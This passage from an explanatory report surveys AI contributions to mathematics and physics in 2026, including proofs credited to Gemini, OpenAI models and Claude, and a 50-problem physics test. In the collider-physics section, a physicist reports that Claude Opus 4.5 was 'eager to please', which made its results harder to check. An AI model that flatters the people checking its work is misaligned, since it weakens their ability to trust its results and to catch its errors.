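Chandrasekaran does not appear to have replied to Oppenheim publicly. On 6 December, Campos Ortiz (2026) was still reporting the criticism in *Jonathan Oppenheim, experto en gravedad cuántica, advierte sobre el supuesto avance*, whose headline quotes Oppenheim calling the claim false.

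An earlier case suggests that even experts can need more than one look to find what is wrong with an idea. In 2025 the physicist Steve Hsu announced a published paper whose main idea had come from GPT-5. In *We are in the era of Science Slop*, Oppenheim (2025) objected that physicists had known the answer to the paper's question for 35 years. He added only after a closer look that the model's idea also pointed in the wrong direction. A parallel search like Brown's could produce thousands of candidate theories, many of which would need the same kind of attention.

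## What AI has contributed to mathematics and physics since the interview

Most of what AI has contributed since the interview is in mathematics, where a reader or a computer can check a proof without an experiment. One of the earlier results came partly from Brown's team. In *The motivic class of the space of genus 0 maps* (2026), Bryan, Elek and colleagues proved a theorem in geometry with a great deal of help from Gemini. The five authors include the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil and two people who worked at Google DeepMind during the project, and they thank Brown for his support and advice.

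### A theorem with Ravi Vakil

The theorem is about flags. In geometry, a flag is a line inside a plane inside a three-dimensional space, and so on. Bryan, Elek and Vakil wanted to count the ways to run a curve of a given degree through the collection of all flags, in a number system with only q numbers. In the simplest case, this means counting fractions of polynomials of degree d that have no common factor and take a fixed value at one point, and there are q²ᵈ⁻¹(q − 1) of them. They had guessed a similar formula for the harder cases, and calculations with ordinary software supported it, but they had no proof.

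The group gave the problem to systems built on Gemini in steps, starting with small special cases. The models solved some of these but couldn't extend the solutions to the general problem. The mathematicians then read the solutions closely, picked out the intermediate results they could see how to generalise, and asked new questions that hinted at a strategy. With these hints, the models wrote complete proofs, first of the original guess and then of a stronger statement. The authors wrote the published version themselves and take responsibility for its correctness.

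In this solved problem, people posed the question, supplied the key generalisation and checked the answer. Vakil and his co-authors still described Gemini's contribution as "a genuine combination of synthesis, retrieval, generalization and innovation". Gemini had probably seen related papers in training, but its proofs did not look very close to any that they knew. Brown would probably call that contribution interpolation. But the models failed to see which parts of a special case would carry over to the general one, and his argument depends on them continuing to improve at that kind of abstraction.

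### Points one unit apart

People had a much smaller part in the disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture. In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart when n points lie on a flat sheet. A row of evenly spaced points gives n − 1 such pairs, and a square grid gives nearly 2n. Erdős found that a grid with carefully chosen spacing gives more pairs than any fixed multiple of n when n is large enough, and he conjectured that no arrangement could give many more. More precisely, for any ε > 0, the number of pairs should stay below n¹⁺ᵋ once n is large enough.

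An OpenAI model showed in 2026 that this is false, so for some fixed ε there are arbitrarily large sets of points with more pairs than that. Noga Alon, Timothy Gowers and other mathematicians followed in May with a paper of remarks on the disproof. This is a clearer case of a solved problem than the theorem about flags, because the model answered a question that a person had posed.

Brown credits the model's patience. That explains why it tried something most mathematicians thought hopeless, but not why it succeeded, because someone patient still has to find the right arrangement of points.

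### The autumn of 2026

In June 2026 Brown said he expected more breakthroughs, and several followed within five months. On 8 September OpenAI released a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can produce infinite speeds in a finite time. This solved one of the million-dollar Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) reports that in October the company's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which concerns how sharply waves can focus. In November AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the pattern of the prime numbers. Oppenheim mentions this proof alongside the Navier–Stokes one.

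Another of these results concerns percolation, which physicists use as a simple model of water seeping through rock. Each tiny channel in the rock is open with probability p, and above a critical value of p, the open channels form an infinite connected network. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) credit AI agents with proving the "dying percolation conjecture", which states that no such network exists exactly at the critical value.

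People had stated all of these questions precisely before a model answered them. In an earlier, more modest result about the Riemann hypothesis, a model came closer to choosing its own target. According to Scientific American, Claude tried 650 ideas that failed, and the staff supervising it offered little more than encouragement. Anthropic says Claude found a new result along the way and searched 54 papers to check that nobody had found it before. Two of the company's mathematicians then examined the work. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, saw evidence that AI can do "interesting mathematical research, as opposed to just solving specific problems". People had still chosen the subject, so the result only partly answers Ginsberg's claim that asking the questions remains a human job.

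### Fifty unpublished problems

In October 2026, Chandra and colleagues wrote that AI agents working alone had "not achieved a notable breakthrough" in theoretical physics. They had just finished the test of 50 unpublished problems that Raju had started. Contributors took some results from their private notes, but more often they altered a calculation from a recent paper so that nobody could guess the new answer from the old one.

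One problem is to calculate the Page time of a particular black hole, roughly the moment when its radiation starts to carry information out. Raju and others had done a similar calculation for a five-dimensional universe. An agent has to find their paper, adapt its equations to four dimensions, and solve them numerically, taking care near the points where they break down. Raju needed about a day, even though he had helped write the original paper. The team made almost every answer a number or a list of numbers so that a program could mark it.

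In September, Kagan-Kans reports, leading models could solve about 60% of the problems collected so far. When the set was complete, GPT-6 Astra appeared to solve nearly 90%. The team then gave it the human solutions and asked where it had gone wrong. The mistakes turned out to be in those solutions, which brought its final score to 49. The whole test cost $116 in computing, or about $2.30 per problem. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46 problems, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the better of two models that anyone can download, solved 27.

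Astra still solved 46 problems without internet access, although many of them depend on formulas from specialist papers. Chandra and colleagues conclude that the leading models have memorised much of the physics literature. This knowledge also helps with real research, but it means a high score reflects memory as well as reasoning.

Each agent took the test only once, so its score is only a rough measure of its ability. A score of 49 out of 50 is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 90% to nearly 100%. Some contributors had also used AI to work out their own answers, so the problems may not have been completely new to the models. But Astra found errors that specialists had missed in their own work, which is hard to attribute to luck or memory.

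The test cannot show whether a model would have thought of the problems. Chandra and colleagues say a calculation with a checkable answer comes late in research, after somebody has constructed a theory, asked a good question about it and turned that question into something a person can calculate. In their experience, agents asked to suggest new problems fix on details that physicists find dull, and are poor at switching to an easier but equally interesting problem when the first one is too hard. The team has no measurements to support this, and says other researchers may have had different experiences.

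The one problem that no model solved happens to resemble the earlier stages. The models were given a curve and had to find the equation that produced it, which is a small version of working back from data to a law. But the question also involved wordplay, and the person who set it knew things that the models did not, so this single question is weak evidence about whether AI can find new laws.

By the definitions used here, the test contributed almost nothing to physics, because people already had answers to its problems. The exceptions are the corrections, which count as research help. Raju told Kagan-Kans there would be no second version because contributors had already supplied the hardest problems they could. Physicists used to give beginners problems like these as an introduction to research. Chandra and colleagues think this no longer makes sense unless everyone understands that the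 aim is to learn the method.

### What physicists use models for

Leading physicists now use models for much more than the literature searches and tutoring that Brown described in 2024. Edward Witten, the most cited living theorist, has credited Claude Opus in recent papers. Juan Maldacena, who discovered the widely studied link between gravity and theories without gravity, acknowledged help from OpenAI's models in two papers this year. He told Kagan-Kans that he uses them for literature searches and calculations, and that many physicists find them useful for calculations that were once too long to attempt.

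Andreas Karch of the University of Texas keeps agents running "24 hours a day". He wrote one of the faulty answers in Raju's test, and he now has Astra check one of his old papers for mistakes each day. It nearly always finds something to comment on. OpenAI gives Karch a free subscription, which may bias his account, but the error in his answer was real.

Alexandru Lupsasca, a physicist at Vanderbilt University, had a similar shock in 2025. He had just published a calculation of new black hole symmetries, which he thought only a handful of people could have done. Harvard Gazette (2026) reports that an OpenAI model then worked through it in less than half an hour, though the model may have drawn on his paper, which was already public. Lupsasca contacted OpenAI and began working on physics with its models.

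All of this is research help. The physicists choose the questions, decide which answers to trust and put their names to the papers.

### From a collider calculation to nine loops

Schwartz tried handing a whole project to Claude Opus 4.5. He chose a calculation in collider physics, the study of what happens when particles smash together, and guided the model using only written instructions, never opening a file himself. He wrote for Anthropic in March 2026 that they finished a paper in two weeks instead of the usual year, after more than 110 drafts. He found the model tireless but also "eager to please", which is a drawback when someone has to check its results. Schwartz posed the question and supervised the work, so this was also research help, though the model did nearly all of the calculating.

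Models have also begun to find new formulas. When particles collide, the scattering amplitude for each outcome determines its probability. Physicists had long assumed that certain amplitudes for gravitons were zero. OpenAI's *Extending single-minus amplitudes to gravitons* (2026) describes how Lupsasca and other physicists used GPT-5.2 Pro to help show that these amplitudes can be nonzero under particular conditions. The work extended a February result about gluons, the particles that hold atomic nuclei together. Anthropic (2026), a competitor of OpenAI, pointed out that the main discovery about gluons was that the amplitude is not zero, and that the model contributed a simpler and more general formula. The human authors posed the problem and took responsibility for the result, so the work falls between research assistance and a problem solved by AI.

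A calculation in September is easier to classify. Physicists work out amplitudes as a series of ever finer corrections, and each new level, or loop, is much more complicated than the last. At a conference in June, Anastasia Volovich called the nine-loop calculation in N=4 super-Yang–Mills a benchmark for any "AI takeover" of the field. This theory is a simplified relative of the ones that describe nuclear forces. The science writer and former physicist Matt von Hippel repeated the challenge on his blog in August. In *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops*, von Hippel (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff used Claude to solve it within a month.

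Claude solved a problem that physicists had posed, but the solution did not need a new idea. Von Hippel explained in *It Got to My Field* (2026), on his blog 4 gravitons, that physicists already had a clear recipe, and that another group had obtained most of the result at about the same time with much less help from AI. The work cost roughly $1,000, compared with about $15 million for the Navier–Stokes proof. Von Hippel said the answer was particularly easy to verify, though he had not seen the model's logs. Anthropic paid him for his article but let him give his own opinion.

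### Claude's black holes

On 17 November Anthropic announced that its newest model had answered two questions about black holes that physicists had been unable to answer. Anthropic's *Claude solves two open problems in the physics of black holes* (2026) begins with the Hawking–Page transition, in which hot gas turns into a black hole above a certain temperature in a universe whose curvature makes it behave like a closed box. Some theories without gravity go through a matching change, and in the early 2000s physicists asked whether this change is sudden or gradual when the particles interact only weakly.

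The answer depends on the sign of one number. Near the transition, the energy that decides which state wins is roughly

F = au² + bu⁴

where u measures how far the system has moved into the new state, and a falls through zero as the temperature rises. If b is positive, the lowest point of F moves smoothly away from u = 0 and the change is gradual. If b is negative, the system jumps. Finding the coefficient of u⁴ requires a very long calculation, and Claude completed it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Credits Claude Fable 5.2 for Weak-Coupling Physics Result* (2026) notes a discrepancy about which model did so, because the preprint of 7 November names only an internal Claude research model.

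Claude's other result is in the modular bootstrap, a method for finding which quantum theories are mathematically possible. Some two-dimensional theories can describe gravity in three dimensions. Each has a number c, which roughly measures how much the theory contains, and a list of allowed energies E. Physicists combine the energies into the sum Z(β) = Σe⁻ᵝᴱ, where β is one divided by the temperature. In any consistent theory, Z(β) equals Z(4π²/β). This fails if the gap above the lowest energy is too large.

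The main question in the field is how large the gap can be, according to *The Spectral Edge at Large Central Charge and Black Hole Statistics* (2026). For large c, physicists long expected a limit of about c/12, the level at which black holes appear. The best limit proved by October was about c/9.797, or 22% higher.

Both of Claude's results count as solved problems because physicists had defined the questions in advance. By early December, outside specialists had had less than three weeks to examine Anthropic's announcement. They can check the results with mathematics alone, because the questions are about what follows from a theory, not whether the theory describes nature. The results therefore avoid the difficulty Brown raised in 2024, that physics has no good verifier.

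### Does Yang–Mills theory exist?

OpenAI may have found a way to make part of physics easier to verify. In 1954 Chen Ning Yang and Robert Mills wrote down the kind of theory that now describes every fundamental force except gravity. Physicists use it with great success, but nobody had proved that its quantum version makes sense by mathematicians' standards. Later in the autumn OpenAI announced a proof, von Hippel reports in *Yang-Mills Exists* on 4 gravitons. The Nobel laureate David Gross assembled a team to check it, and the team is withholding the proof until they have finished checking it and written a decent explanation. Some mathematicians want OpenAI to release it at once.

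If the proof is right, it solves another problem. A computer can check the logic, but physicists have to decide whether the mathematical object in the proof is Yang–Mills theory. Von Hippel thinks the proof will probably hold up.

He also explains why it could matter to physicists who never doubted the theory. Models are good at mathematics partly because they can practise on problems that software marks. If people can express a physical theory in Lean, a programming language for checking proofs, models can practise on physics in the same way. Many disputes about quantum gravity are mathematical, such as whether the different versions of string theory are really one theory, and a model might settle some of them with a proof.

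### Can people follow the results?

On the Dwarkesh Podcast in July 2026, Patel asked Brown whether humans would understand what AI discovers. Brown described the mathematician Terence Tao's worry about "indigestion", that models might produce billion-line proofs in Lean that guarantee a theorem is true without helping anyone understand why. Brown thinks this is possible but not very likely, because he expects models to become "superhuman explainers" as well as superhuman provers. A model could keep rewriting a difficult proof until people could follow it.

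His best evidence was another Erdős problem, which he did not name. A model had solved it a few months earlier in ordinary mathematical language, without Lean. Mathematicians understood the central idea well enough to prove new theorems with it in a follow-up paper. Reusing an idea is a much better sign of understanding than accepting a proof. Brown also called the disproof of the unit distance conjecture "totally comprehensible", then conceded that he meant comprehensible to some mathematicians.

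The record since the interview is mixed. Bryan and colleagues found some of Gemini's proofs "already very accomplished" and based their strategy on its solutions to the easy cases. But von Hippel finds the AI-written papers OpenAI has released poorly written, and Gross's team decided the Yang–Mills proof needed an explanation before anyone else saw it.

Brown's own point about verifiers also gives a reason to doubt his hope. Software can check a model's proofs thousands of times a day, but it can't reliably check whether a reader has understood them. Companies can ask people to judge explanations, but that is slower and more expensive, so models may improve faster at proving things than at explaining them.
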